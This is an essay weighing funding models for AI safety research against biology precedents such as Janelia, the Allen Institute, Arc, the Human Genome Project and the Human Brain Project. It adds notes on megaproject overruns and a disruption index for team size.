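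The comparison with DNA sequencing is imperfect because a letter of DNA is the same under any theory of disease, whereas labels such as "deceptive" depend on a disputed definition. Some AI safety data is like DNA in this respect, including the commands an agent ran and the internal values a model computed. A safety FRO's data will therefore depend less on disputed definitions if the FRO records what models do and lets users add their own labels. Before funding one, a donor could ask several research groups that disagree about alignment whether they would use the product. If only one group would, the donor is betting on that group's theory, and a research grant would be a cheaper way to do that.

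## Janelia, the Allen Institute and Arc as privately funded research campuses

An FRO needs an agreed final aim, which much of alignment research lacks. A research campus can work on a hard problem for decades and change its aims along the way. Three American campuses, all in biology, have tried different versions of this approach. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large medical research charity, opened the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia in 2006. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started the Allen Institute in Seattle in 2003. A group of scientists and technology donors launched the Arc Institute in California in 2021.

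### Small groups at Janelia

In 2001 HHMI was supporting about 300 scientists at universities. It considered adding 60 more but decided to build a campus instead. Gerald Rubin, the geneticist who took over the planning in 2002, looked for models among laboratories that had been unusually productive. According to Janelia Research Campus, he settled on Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England. Both had kept their groups small, paid for research internally and expected group leaders to do experiments themselves. Rubin told Harvard Magazine in *The Janelia Experiment* that people don't have meaningful interactions with more than about 20 others.

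Rubin and HHMI's president, Erin O'Shea, reviewed the results in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* (2019). The campus then had 190 people in 41 laboratories, an average of fewer than five each. A new group leader received money for two staff and free use of expert workshops that could build instruments, write software or breed animals. Nobody had tenure, and many recruits gave it up elsewhere to join. They also did not apply for government grants, because, Rubin told *Virginia Living*, grant committees tend to avoid risky work.

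Small laboratories were good at inventing tools but often could not make them usable by hundreds of others. In 2008 Janelia therefore created project teams, each with its own full-time staff and a project scientist in charge. Janelia says it later had about 60 people on five large projects. A project team is much like an FRO inside a permanent institute, except that the institute can keep the staff when the project ends.

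Janelia's facility cost $500 million, according to Kirsten Weir's report on the opening in *The Scientist*. It opened with ten group leaders and six fellows, as Juhi Yajnik reported in *HHMI Looking for Farm Hands*. The yearly budget was $80 million in the early years, and an undated flyer from Janelia Research Campus gives $130 million and about 600 employees. In 2019 Rubin and O'Shea planned to expand from roughly 45 group leaders to 60, but HHMI's tax filings, reproduced on Impala's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute* page, list only 43 in the year to August 2025.

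### Calcium sensors and the fly connectome

Janelia's most widely used product is probably GCaMP, a family of proteins that let scientists watch neurons fire. When a neuron fires, calcium flows into it. GCaMP combines a fluorescent protein with one that changes shape when it binds calcium, and this change makes the fluorescent protein glow more brightly. Scientists add the gene for GCaMP to an animal's neurons and film the flashes through a microscope.

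A Japanese group made the first GCaMP in 2001, but it was too dim for many experiments. Janelia's scientists published a much better version in 2009, and a project team then made and tested many variants to find more sensitive ones. By 2019 other scientists had cited Janelia's three main GCaMP papers over 3,600 times, and the DNA supplier Addgene had sent out more than 4,800 copies of Janelia's GCaMP DNA. Most FROs can't yet offer evidence of use this strong.

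The second project, a complete wiring diagram of the fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, took much longer. Janelia began it in 2008 and finished in 2025, according to Virtual Fly Brain's *The history of fruit fly connectomics at Janelia* (2026). The team's preferred microscope shaves a few nanometres off a block of tissue with a beam of ions, photographs the new surface, and repeats. A fault partway through can ruin the sample, and the team spent nearly a decade making the machine reliable enough to run continuously. Software developed with Google then traced the neurons through the images.

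A five-year FRO that started in 2008 would have closed in 2013, before the microscope was finished. This is the best argument for a permanent campus, although an FRO might have chosen a quicker method. Janelia itself used one in a separate project, in which its scientists photographed 7,062 slices of a fly's brain with two fast electron microscopes, producing 21 million images (Fly Research Portal, 2018). Hundreds of scientists, including leaders at Princeton, later turned these images into a map of more than 140,000 neurons (The New York Times, *After a decade, scientists unveil fly brain in stunning detail*). This map appeared a year before Janelia's own but did not include the nerve cord.

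Before Janelia opened, Rubin told Physics Today that in twenty years he wanted to see discoveries that would not have happened without it. In 2019 he and O'Shea were confident that it had met this "deletion test", at least over the same span of time. But they were judging their own institution, and they conceded that even after another decade it would be hard to compare Janelia's tools with the usual output of academic laboratories. HHMI could have funded 60 university scientists instead, and nobody has published an estimate of what they would have done.

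### The closures of 2026

Rubin and O'Shea also found that Janelia drifted towards ordinary academic habits unless its managers resisted. People wanted to continue successful programmes, and scientists began to care more about individual credit than about shared, risky projects. To prevent this, Rubin and O'Shea planned to replace each research area after 15 years. Janelia started a programme on the mechanisms of thought in 2019 and another on the physiology of cells in 2022.

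In June 2026 Janelia announced a large project on *Danionella*, a tiny fish whose head stays transparent in adulthood, so scientists can film its whole brain while it behaves. The number of scientists working on the fish should rise from about 10 to 100 or more, according to Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026). Janelia is also building an AI system to suggest hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the data, as part of an HHMI programme that will spend $500 million on AI over ten years.

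*Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* (McMurray, 2026) reported that Janelia would also close both existing programmes, seven and four years into their terms, and phase out rodent research. Six to eight rodent laboratories must wind down. Their leaders have about three years to finish and find new posts, and each leader will get an additional $1 million. Rubin, now Janelia's head of biology, said the two programmes employed first-rate scientists but failed the deletion test, since other institutions would have done the work anyway.

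Some of the scientists told McMurray they felt betrayed. One group leader said that four or five years is long enough to set up a difficult experiment but too short to publish much from it. Janelia had encouraged its scientists to take that risk and had barred them from outside grants, so they will now compete for jobs with fewer papers and no funding of their own. A neuroscientist at Columbia thought the fish was the right animal for Janelia to pick, while one at the University of Washington called it a "niche topic of uncertain value".

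It is too early to judge the choice of animal, but the episode is instructive about how to close a programme. The extra payments come to $8 million at most, about 6% of a year's budget, so a campus can afford to treat departing staff well. The bigger problem may be that future recruits will not believe a promise to support a research area for 15 years.

### The Allen Institute's central datasets

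The Allen Institute started with a product, an atlas showing where each gene is active in the mouse brain. Paul Allen gave $100 million in seed money in September 2003 (Allen Institute, *Paul G. Allen Commits $100 Million to Brain Research*). He rejected the original idea of paying a consortium of university centres around the country because he thought it would be too hard to fit together the pieces from several sites, and he wanted one building in Seattle instead (Xconomy, *Allan Jones, the Force Behind Paul Allen’s Vision for Brain Science*, 2012). Rodriques gave much the same reason for FROs sixteen years later.

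To make the atlas, staff cut mouse brains into thin slices and treated each slice with a probe that sticks to the RNA copied from one gene. They photographed where the probe stuck, then repeated the process for about 20,000 genes. A professor could have done this for a few genes, but doing it for all of them required following the same procedure every time so that users could compare one gene with another.

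The Allen Institute had promised the atlas within five years (Choi, *Scientists welcome billionaire's brain project*) and finished it in three (Connecticut Public, *After Paul Allen Co-Founded Microsoft, He Changed Brain Science Forever*, 2018). The institute says other scientists have cited the atlas thousands of times.

Up to this point the institute looked very much like an FRO, with one dataset, a deadline and a budget of about $20 million a year if the seed money had lasted the full five years. Instead of closing, it used its methods to map gene activity in the human brain from 2010, and in 2012 Allen committed another $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. The institute added divisions for cell science in 2014, immunology in 2018 and neural dynamics in 2021, according to the Seattle news site GeekWire. A donor's death can easily end an institute that depends on yearly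 gifts. Allen died in 2018, and $125 million from his estate paid for the immunology division.

The brain division also kept making large datasets. In April 2025 the institute, Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections. The map came from the IARPA programme that Rodriques had cited as an example of the failings of academic consortia, but this collaboration succeeded. Baylor recorded the neurons' activity while the mouse watched videos, the Allen Institute sliced and imaged the tissue, and Princeton traced the wiring. The recordings relied on GCaMP, so a tool from Janelia helped the Allen Institute produce its data.

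In 2016 the institute's leaders Christof Koch and Allan Jones argued that a professor working with a student and a postdoctoral fellow could not make sense of something as complex as the brain, and cited the large teams of particle physics as a model (GeekWire). The atlas supports the narrower claim that a central team can produce uniform data quickly once somebody has decided what to measure.

### Arc's investigators and technology centres

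During the COVID-19 pandemic, Stripe chief executive Patrick Collison and the scientists Silvana Konermann and Patrick Hsu worked on Fast Grants, which funded research at short notice. When Fast Grants surveyed its recipients, more than 70% said they would change their focus "a lot" if they could spend their grant money freely, according to Route Fifty's *Silicon Valley's New Obsession* (2022). Collison, Konermann and Hsu launched Arc in December 2021 to give up to 15 core investigators that freedom for eight years at a time.

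Donors pledged more than $650 million to the Arc Institute (Stanford University, 2021). Good Ventures, the foundation that has long been Coefficient Giving's main funder, gave $24 million over eight years (*Arc Institute — General Support*). Arc's investigators can also hold posts at its partner universities, which are Stanford, Berkeley and the University of California, San Francisco. Arc employs professional technical staff in five technology centres, which run experiments too large for one laboratory (Arc Institute).

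Two of Arc's early results came from different parts of this design. In June 2024 Hsu's laboratory and its collaborators described a new way to edit DNA, based on bacterial genes that jump from place to place. The edit is guided by a strand of RNA with two loops, one that recognizes the site to edit and one that recognizes the DNA to insert. Scientists can reprogram each loop separately. A small group did this work out of curiosity, and Arc's founders had wanted to free such research from grant applications.

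Evo 2, an AI model released in February 2025, needed a much larger team. The model learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, as a chatbot's underlying model learns to predict the next piece of text. Arc and its partner universities trained it with the chip company Nvidia on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and can process a million letters at once. Mutations that make a sequence much less probable according to the model are more likely to be harmful. In a test on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, the model separated harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones with over 90% accuracy. Anyone can download the model, its code and its training data.

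Arc is now spending more on joint projects like this. In 2025 it won a grant from the Audacious Project, which pools gifts from several donors, to predict how human cells respond to changes. Arc's technology centres plan to run over a billion cell experiments, many of which use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter a gene and then measure the effects. Konermann said the project was beyond what a single donor could support (Arc Institute). Arc set out to back people over projects, but it now has some very large projects. Its core investigators may still be as free as ever, but the joint projects will compete for Arc's limited money and its best engineers.

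Arc is also less financially secure than its $650 million founding pledge suggests. Wikiwand's *Arc Institute* page gives a budget of $82.8 million and 14 faculty in 2024, and Ransohoff's more recent figure is about $150 million a year. The pledge would last just under eight years at the first rate and a little over four at the second, so Arc will have to keep raising money to honour its offer of renewable terms.

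### What each campus decides centrally

| | Janelia | Allen Institute | Arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding money | About $500 million for the facility, then HHMI's endowment | $100 million | Over $650 million in pledges |
| First major output | Improved GCaMP, 2009 | Mouse brain atlas, 2006 | RNA-guided DNA editing, 2024 |
| Time from decision or announcement | 8 years | 3 years | 2.5 years |
| Central decisions | Research areas, project teams, size of groups | What to measure and how | Joint projects, technology centres |
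| Left to scientists | Questions within an area | Mostly what outside users do with the data | Questions, for eight years |

Five of Janelia's eight years passed between HHMI's decision and the opening, and construction took up much of that time. The Allen Institute knew exactly what it wanted to make, and Arc could use an existing research park and university partners. A safety institute that receives its first large gift in mid-2027 should rent its offices, because it might have something to show by 2030 if it copied Allen or Arc, but only by about 2035 if it followed Janelia's schedule.

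All three campuses found leaders among people already involved with the institute or its funder, and no donor paid for an institute first and then looked for someone to run it. Rubin was a vice-president of HHMI when he became Janelia's first director. His successor, Ron Vale, had been an HHMI scientist since 1995, and Nelson Spruston had worked at Janelia for 13 years when he took over in 2024 (Janelia Research Campus, *Janelia names Nelson Spruston its third Executive Director*). Konermann and Hsu founded Arc and still run it. Jones joined Allen's company in April 2003, five months before the institute's launch, while the plan was still changing.

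### What carries over to AI safety

Combining small groups with project teams would suit AI safety well. For example, a few researchers could look for new ways to detect deception in an AI model, and a team of engineers could turn the best method into software that outsiders can run on many models. The two kinds of team need different managers and different rewards, as Janelia learned. A safety campus would not have to plan its whole programme in advance, so it would avoid some of the trouble an FRO would have with alignment.

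The campuses also have a useful record of training leaders. Janelia hired a fifth of its group leaders straight from graduate school. Rubin and O'Shea said such people rarely put themselves forward, so the campus had to seek them out. According to Janelia's flyer, 41% of its postdoctoral fellows have become faculty members or group leaders. A safety campus that did as well would add to the field's supply of research managers, although not for several years.

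Recruiting would be harder for an AI safety campus, however. Janelia chose a few dozen group leaders from a profession with many thousands of members, so it needed to appeal to only a small minority of them. Janelia has more than 350 scientists, and by McAleese's count, AI safety had about 600 technical researchers in 2025. A safety campus of the same size would need over half of them, or would have to recruit mainly from computer science, security and other fields.

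Janelia and Arc's benefits for scientists are also less attractive to people in AI. A professor who moves to either can stop writing grant applications and get help from expert engineers. A researcher at an AI company already has both, along with several times the pay and far more computing power than a campus could provide. HHMI's *Manager of Molecular Genomics and Flow Cytometry* advertisement lists a salary range of about $106,000 to $172,000 at Janelia, with most new hires in the lower half. A safety campus would have to pay much more or offer something the companies can't, such as the freedom to publish bad news about any company's models.

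When the biology campuses needed scarce AI skills, they worked with companies. Google helped Janelia trace neurons, and Nvidia helped Arc train Evo 2. Neither company had much reason to care what the science would show. But an AI developer that helped a safety campus examine the developer's own models would have a strong interest in the results, as would a donor whose fortune was in the developer's shares.

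HHMI's finances suggest that a large endowment could protect a campus from its donors. HHMI's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the years ended August 31, 2025 and 2024* (2025) report net assets of $27.6 billion and yearly expenses of $1.05 billion, or 3.8% of those assets. HHMI funds itself from its investments and rarely accepts gifts. To support a campus costing $130 million a year at the same rate, a donor would need to give about $3.4 billion, which is less than 5% of the value of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund in November 2026. A campus endowed with Anthropic shares would have to sell them and diversify, or its budget would still depend on the company it was studying.

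A permanent endowment makes less sense for people who expect AI to transform society within ten years. Running the same campus for ten years would cost $1.3 billion, even if the money earned nothing. If the donor paid it all at the start, the campus would be as independent as an endowed one until the money ran out. A donor with $3.4 billion could fund two such campuses and have $800 million left over.

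Paying in advance would also let the campus keep its promises. Janelia's scientists depended entirely on HHMI and had no recourse when it changed its plans. A safety campus will probably have to change direction more often than Janelia, because AI models change much faster than the animals Janelia studies. It could plan its research areas for five years at a time instead of 15 and set aside two years' funding for each group from the start. A group would keep that money if the campus closed its research area early.

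## The Human Genome Project and the Human Brain Project

A research campus has a single employer, whose managers can change its plans, while the largest scientific projects divide the work among many institutions, often in several countries, and commit public money to a shared goal for ten years or more. Two such projects in biology ended very differently. The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read all of a human being's DNA and finished in 2003, ahead of schedule. The Human Brain Project started in 2013, and its best-known aim was to simulate a human brain. It had not done so when it closed in 2023.

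Both projects relied on government money and did much of their work on computers, and both faced opposition from scientists who thought the money would do more good as ordinary grants. But a brain is much harder to study than a string of DNA, and we can't tell from two cases which of their many differences mattered. A third project, on the material graphene, helps a little with the comparison because it began under the same European scheme as the brain project, with the same promised budget.

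### Mapping before sequencing

The human genome has about 3 billion chemical letters. In the 1980s scientists began arguing about whether to read, or "sequence", all of them. According to The Scientist's *NIH to Fund Genome Grants*, advisers to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, wanted it to keep making grants to individual scientists instead of starting a major genome initiative. Advisers to the Department of Energy wanted that department to lead one.

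In 1988 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, proposed a compromise. Its report, *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome*, recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion in total. The two agencies were then spending about $30 million a year on early genome work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Effort to Map Every Human Gene Sought*. To protect other biologists, the committee asked for new money, equal to about 3% of federal spending on biological research, and wanted experts to review every award. The biologist David Baltimore still urged caution in a speech that year, according to The Scientist's *NAS Report*.

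The committee's most important technical advice was to put off most of the sequencing, because existing methods were too slow and expensive. The early money would pay for maps and better technology. One kind of map shows the order of DNA fragments along a chromosome, so a laboratory that later sequences a fragment knows where it belongs. Maps would have been useful even if sequencing had never become cheap, because they helped scientists search for disease genes.

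The committee could also say how far the technology had to improve. It suggested pilot projects that would each read about 1 million letters in a row, 5 to 10 times the longest stretch anyone had read. The record was therefore 100,000 to 200,000 letters, and the whole genome was 15,000 to 30,000 times longer. Each part of the project was supposed to have the potential to improve scale or efficiency by a factor of 5 to 10. Five sevenfold improvements would multiply capacity by 7⁵, or about 17,000. This is a crude measure, since the length of a stretch isn't the same as the cost of reading it, but it shows that people could divide the required improvement into steps.

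Studying smaller genomes, such as those of yeast and a worm, would give scientists practice and help them interpret the human one. The committee also suggested that an independent unit reread a sample of each laboratory's DNA to check for mistakes.

### Pilots, open data and a rival

By 1990 the technology had improved enough for the U.S. Department of Energy (1990) to publish more specific five-year goals for maps, sequencing, other organisms, data and ethics. The agencies revised these goals in 1993. Large-scale human sequencing did not begin until April 1996, when six American centres started a trial with $60 million over three years, about 2% of the project's planned cost. They aimed to read 3% of human DNA in the first two years. The agency running the trial would expand the work only if the trial succeeded, according to BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research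 news* (1996).

Two months earlier, the leaders of the main laboratories had met in Bermuda and agreed to put any assembled stretch of more than about 1,000 letters of DNA online, if possible within a day. They also agreed not to patent this raw sequence. The Bermuda rules reduced the conflict between publishing papers and finishing the shared work, which Rodriques later described in brain mapping. They also let everyone see how much each laboratory was producing.

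The 1988 committee had opposed creating one or a few large sequencing centres at that stage, partly because competition would show which groups were best. After the trial, funders concentrated the work, and four American centres and the Sanger Centre in Britain did most of it.

In 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, to sequence the genome faster than the public project and sell access to the results. Celera broke the whole genome into small fragments, read them, and used computers to reassemble them by matching their overlaps. The public project did the same with one mapped piece at a time. This was slower but less prone to error, because human DNA is full of repeated passages that a computer can easily misplace.

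The public laboratories responded to the competition from Celera by bringing their deadlines forward and aiming for a rough draft first. They completed the draft in June 2000, a year ahead of schedule according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals*, and announced it jointly with Celera. Celera had used the public data as well as its own, so it is hard to say how quickly it could have worked alone.

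In April 2003 the US genome institute, NHGRI, announced that the project had met all its goals more than two years before the 2005 deadline (NHGRI (2003)). NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* puts the cost at about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, compared with the estimate of $3 billion. This figure excludes what Britain and other countries spent on their share of the work.

The genome was finished only by the project's own definition. According to NHGRI, the sequence covered about 99% of the regions that contain genes, with 99.99% accuracy, but NHGRI's *Human Genome Project* gives only "over 90%" for the whole genome. The machines of the time could not handle the rest, which other scientists did not complete until 2022. Outsiders could still check the project's claim because laboratories can measure coverage and accuracy.

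The institute also cites an estimate that every dollar invested returned $178. That return consists of nearly $1 trillion of economic output from genomics up to 2012, much of which might have happened without the project. The case for calling the project a success doesn't depend on this estimate.

### Henry Markram's simulated brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), said in a 2009 talk that he wanted to build a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain (quoted in Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*). He planned to work from the bottom up. Scientists would collect data on cells and their connections, starting with the mouse, and assemble them into a model that ran on a supercomputer. They would then compare the model with experiments to find what data were missing.

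One objection was that nobody knew which details a model had to include. Two neurons of the same type can behave differently, and the differences may affect how a brain works. *Charismatic and Visionary Leaders* argues that Markram's method recorded this variety and then averaged it away, so the model would leave out part of what it was meant to explain. The essay concedes that no one else had a simple solution either.

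The European Commission was looking for bold projects. In 2011 six proposals competed to become "flagships", each worth €100 million a year for ten years, and the Commission chose the brain project and one on graphene. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who took part in the brain project's early phase, recalls in *Flagship Afterthoughts* (2023) that most participants thought from the start that it was unlikely to simulate a whole brain within ten years. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who did not take part, doubts that the project would have won the money "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it" (quoted in *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Scientific American, reprinted from a 2023 report in *Nature*).

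The written proposal was more careful than the publicity. According to *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, the Commission's final review by Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), the proposal promised to build a computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Supporters could therefore describe the product from the beginning as either a simulated brain or a set of shared computers and databases.

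The €1 billion was also less definite than it sounded. The Commission would provide about half, and the rest was supposed to come mostly from national governments through separate "partnering projects". In the end, the project received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. The EU therefore paid about four-fifths of its half, while everyone else paid about two-fifths of theirs. (Pipa and colleagues call the whole €607 million EU funding, but the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* states that it includes partners' contributions.)

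### The revolt of 2014

A three-person executive committee, which included Markram, ran the project. In 2014 it cut most of the project's research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and perception, and 18 laboratories left. On 7 July a group of neuroscientists sent the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which called the project too narrow and badly governed and asked for an independent review. If the Commission refused, the neuroscientists wanted it to spend the money on ordinary grants, and they promised not to apply for partnering projects.

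Theil (2015) reports in *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong and How to Fix It* that more than 150 scientists signed at first and the total soon passed 800. Their boycott threatened the half of the budget that depended on national funders. Research Professional News reported in 2015 that those funders were already reluctant to take part.

The Commission's own review after the first year had been positive, according to the project's slides in FLAG-ERA's *Human Brain Project Board Of funders 17 Septembre 2015* (2015). Reviewers who check whether a project delivered the work it promised for the year can easily approve a project whose overall aim is wrong.

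A mediation committee of 27 people, chaired by Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany, reported in March 2015. It largely agreed with the critics and objected that a few leading scientists held too much power, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015). The committee asked the project to choose achievable long-term aims, set fewer priorities, bring back cognitive neuroscience, and open part of the budget to outsiders. By then the project had dissolved its three-person executive and passed its powers to a board of 22, according to Science|Business's *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says*.

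Accounts differ on how much the science changed. Pipa and colleagues say that the project "responded in full" to the recommendations. Peter Dayan, who was on the mediation committee and had signed the open letter, told Science|Business that the project had adopted much of the governance advice but only a "comparatively minor-to-modest fraction" of the scientific advice (*€1B Human Brain Project back on track after Commission signs new contract*). Dayan spoke soon after the mediation, so later changes may have met some of his concerns.

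The new leaders, who were increasingly based at Jülich instead of EPFL, put more effort into brain imaging and simplified models of large groups of neurons. In 2016 the project launched six computing platforms, which at first worked almost independently. Staff spent much of the project's last three years joining them into one service, EBRAINS, where scientists can find brain data, use simulation software and run large calculations.

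Frégnac says the Human Brain Project filled 52 well-paid administrative posts at the start and planned to spend €70 million to €80 million on administration, as much as on its entire theoretical neuroscience programme. He also found that, although the grant ran for ten years, scientists' contracts were shorter on average than under regular grants, so the project kept losing people who knew how its work fitted together.

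### The case that the brain project succeeded

The project's defenders judge it by its infrastructure. In its closing statement, the Human Brain Project quoted its 2012 goal to "lay the technical foundation" for a new kind of brain research and said it had achieved it. By September 2023, its EBRAINS platform had 8,475 users from about 1,500 institutions. John Ngai, who directs the rival American brain initiative, called EBRAINS a valuable tool.

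Some of the science is also impressive. The project's atlas combines maps of about 200 brain areas with data on their cells, genes and connections, and scientists used it to identify six areas nobody had described before. Another group builds a simplified model of an epilepsy patient's brain from scans, simulates seizures in it, and uses the results to suggest where surgeons should operate. A trial in French hospitals recruited 356 people to test whether this makes surgery more successful, but it had not reported results when Pipa and colleagues completed their review in July 2024. These models are far less detailed than the simulated brain Markram described, but a model can be useful if it has enough detail for its purpose.

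Pipa and colleagues were very positive about the project, praising its "transformative impact". All five reviewers had worked on earlier evaluations of the project, and the interviewees they listed as examples came from inside it. They did not estimate what the same money would have produced as ordinary grants. They acknowledged that the user figures do not separate regular users from people who logged in once. The atlas had about 1,500 unique users a month in 2024, which seems modest for a flagship product, though many of them may be specialists who depend on it.

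Even this favourable review found the work on brain-inspired AI fragmented, with little direct impact on the applications originally planned. It also found that the connection between the robotics work and EBRAINS was still unclear at the end. Frégnac makes the broader complaint that the project changed its objectives and reviewers so often that nobody could follow its progress against one standard from start to finish. Pipa and colleagues report that the project exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets, but many of those targets measured the use of EBRAINS, which was not what had made the project famous.

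It seems fair to call the Human Brain Project a moderately successful infrastructure programme that won its funding partly by promising a simulated brain. Calling it a failure ignores the tools it produced that scientists use. But if a project can promise a simulated brain and then be judged on a shared computing service, almost any large project could be called a success.

### What separated the two

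| | Human Genome Project | Human Brain Project |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The order of 3 billion letters, to a stated accuracy | A simulated brain in the publicity, a computing infrastructure in the contract |
| Technology at the start | Methods that worked but cost too much | No agreement on which details to simulate |
| Agreement among scientists | Early opposition, followed by a compromise plan | Early opposition, followed by a revolt |
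| Authority | Two American agencies, foreign partners and competing centres | Three people until 2015, then a board of 22 |
| Changes of course | Revised goals and a trial before expansion | A public protest, then several changes of management |

The definition of the product probably mattered most, because it affected everything else. When two genome laboratories disagreed about methods, their managers could compare cost and error rates. The brain project had no similar test for choosing between collecting more data on cells and studying behaviour, so the outcome depended on who controlled the budget. Moving power from three people to 22 made the decisions fairer but did not give the board a better way to tell who was right.

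Both projects concentrated authority, but at different stages. The genome project ended with a few dominant centres, which it chose after they had competed on the same task. The brain project began with its founder in charge and a plan built around his preferred method.

The graphene flagship's results suggest that the European funding scheme was not the main problem. According to Frégnac, the flagship delivered 60% to 70% of the specific applications it had promised, and 17 spin-off companies raised more than €130 million. These figures come partly from the flagship itself and from a study it commissioned. Even so, the same scheme worked better for a project whose leaders had organized it around industrial products, although graphene may also have been an easier subject.

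The genome project might also have succeeded because its subject was easier. The comparison is still useful to a donor, because people could judge the difficulty in advance. In 1988 scientists could say what would count as a genome sequence and roughly how much their methods had to improve, while in 2013 no one could do either for a simulated human brain.

### How often megaprojects overrun

The Human Genome Project was unusual in finishing early and under its estimate. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of project management, reported in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) that nine out of ten megaprojects cost more than planned. Overruns of up to 50%, adjusted for inflation, are common, and larger ones are not rare. The Channel Tunnel cost 80% more than its budget and the Sydney Opera House 1,400% more. He found no improvement over the 70 years covered by the data.

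Benefits tend to fall short as well. In *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), Flyvbjerg reports that twelve urban railways cost on average 40.3% more than forecast and carried 47.8% fewer passengers. Passengers per unit of money spent were therefore about 37% of the forecast (0.522 ÷ 1.403). In a 2023 book with Dan Gardner, he drew on more than 16,000 projects and found that 8.5% met both their budgets and their deadlines, and only 0.5% also delivered the expected benefits.

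Most of this evidence comes from construction. Flyvbjerg's original study covered 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels, and his later samples added dams, power stations, computer systems and other projects. He attributes the pattern to optimism and to planners who deliberately understate costs to get approval.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction, dispute both Flyvbjerg's explanation and the way he measures overruns. He compares the final cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, before engineers have settled the design. Suppose a city approves a railway at $100 million, adds two stations before signing contracts for $130 million, and ends up paying $150 million. The overrun is 50% by Flyvbjerg's method but only about 15% measured from the contract price, and some of the difference paid for the extra stations. Even his papers give different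 figures for Boston's Big Dig road tunnel, 220% in one and 275% in another. Still, his starting point is the right one for a donor, who also has to decide before the design is final.

These rates apply to the buildings and computing clusters that a large safety laboratory might need. If a donor gives a laboratory $1 billion and its $500 million computing centre costs 50% more than planned, the money left for research falls from $500 million to $250 million.

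Measures of cost, schedule and benefits tell a donor much less about the research itself. A research project with a fixed grant rarely overspends, because its leaders do less work when the money runs short. The Human Brain Project would look excellent on cost and schedule, since it spent 39% less than its headline budget and closed after the planned ten years. Its benefits are harder to measure, because it delivered none of them if the product was a simulated brain, and perhaps all of them if the product was EBRAINS.

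The average outcome also matters less in research than in railways, because a scientific tool can turn out to be a hundred times as useful as expected, while a railway won't carry a hundred times the expected number of passengers. Flyvbjerg's figures are therefore a good reason to distrust a laboratory's budget and opening date, but only weak evidence against its research.

### A ten-year programme to explain a frontier model

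A ten-year, $1 billion project to explain the full workings of one of the most capable AI models would be a very large undertaking in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Calling it a genome project for AI would be misleading, because the company that trains a model already has the equivalent of the genome sequence when training ends. It has a complete record of the model's parameters and can record every value the model computes. The project would have to explain what all those numbers do together, which is much closer to what the Human Brain Project attempted.

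More data might not help. Frégnac cites work by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied neuroscientists' methods to a simple computer chip whose design engineers already understood. The methods did not produce a meaningful account of how the chip worked, regardless of the amount of data. AI researchers have one great advantage over neuroscientists, since they can change any value inside a model and run it again with everything else the same, but they may still lack the concepts they need to understand it.

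Researchers would also disagree about what "full" means. Some would want an account of every parameter, while others would be satisfied if they could predict when the model will lie. A board could instead set a test in which outsiders make 1,000 changes to the model's internal values and the team uses its explanation to predict how each one alters the model's behaviour. The board would have to rule out predictions from a second AI model that nobody understands, because a team could pass that way without explaining anything.

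Models also go out of date too quickly for a ten-year study of one of them, but the genome project's use of yeast and worms suggests an alternative. A programme could begin with small open-weight models and move to larger ones, recording the resources each explanation requires. If these grow much faster than the size of the model, the team will never catch up with frontier models.

As written, the proposal does not define its product well enough, and its methods are not ready. Scientists would also disagree about whether a full explanation is possible, so a director committed to one method should not control the whole budget. A better first step would be to copy the sequencing trial of 1996 and give about six groups with different methods three years to explain the same small models. That trial cost $60 million, or perhaps $125 million in today's money. If no group could predict the effects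 of the outsiders' changes, the donor would still have most of the $1 billion.

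## Team size and the kind of discovery a team makes

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) reported that small teams tend to open new lines of research while large teams extend existing ones. A donor could cite this famous study to support funding six small groups rather than one large laboratory. Other scholars have since disputed both the size and the direction of the effect, most recently in October 2026. The study also measured team size by the number of authors per paper, not by the size of the institutions that employ them.

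### The disruption index

Two physics papers show what the study tried to measure. In 1987 Per Bak and two colleagues proposed a new model of how physical systems gradually approach a point of sudden change. In 1995 Davis and colleagues made a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that Einstein had predicted in the 1920s. The two papers received similar numbers of citations, but later papers usually cited Bak's paper alone and Davis's together with the earlier work it built on.

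The disruption index turns this difference into a number. For any paper,

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later works that cite only the paper, b is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and c is the number that cite only its references. Suppose a = 60, b = 20 and c = 20. Then D = (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. If a and b swap values, D falls to −0.4, although the paper still has 80 citations.

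The index runs from −1, for work that only develops earlier ideas, to 1, for work that entirely displaces them. Bak's paper scores 0.86 and Davis's scores −0.58. A low-scoring paper can still be important; Davis's helped win a Nobel Prize.

### What the 2019 study found

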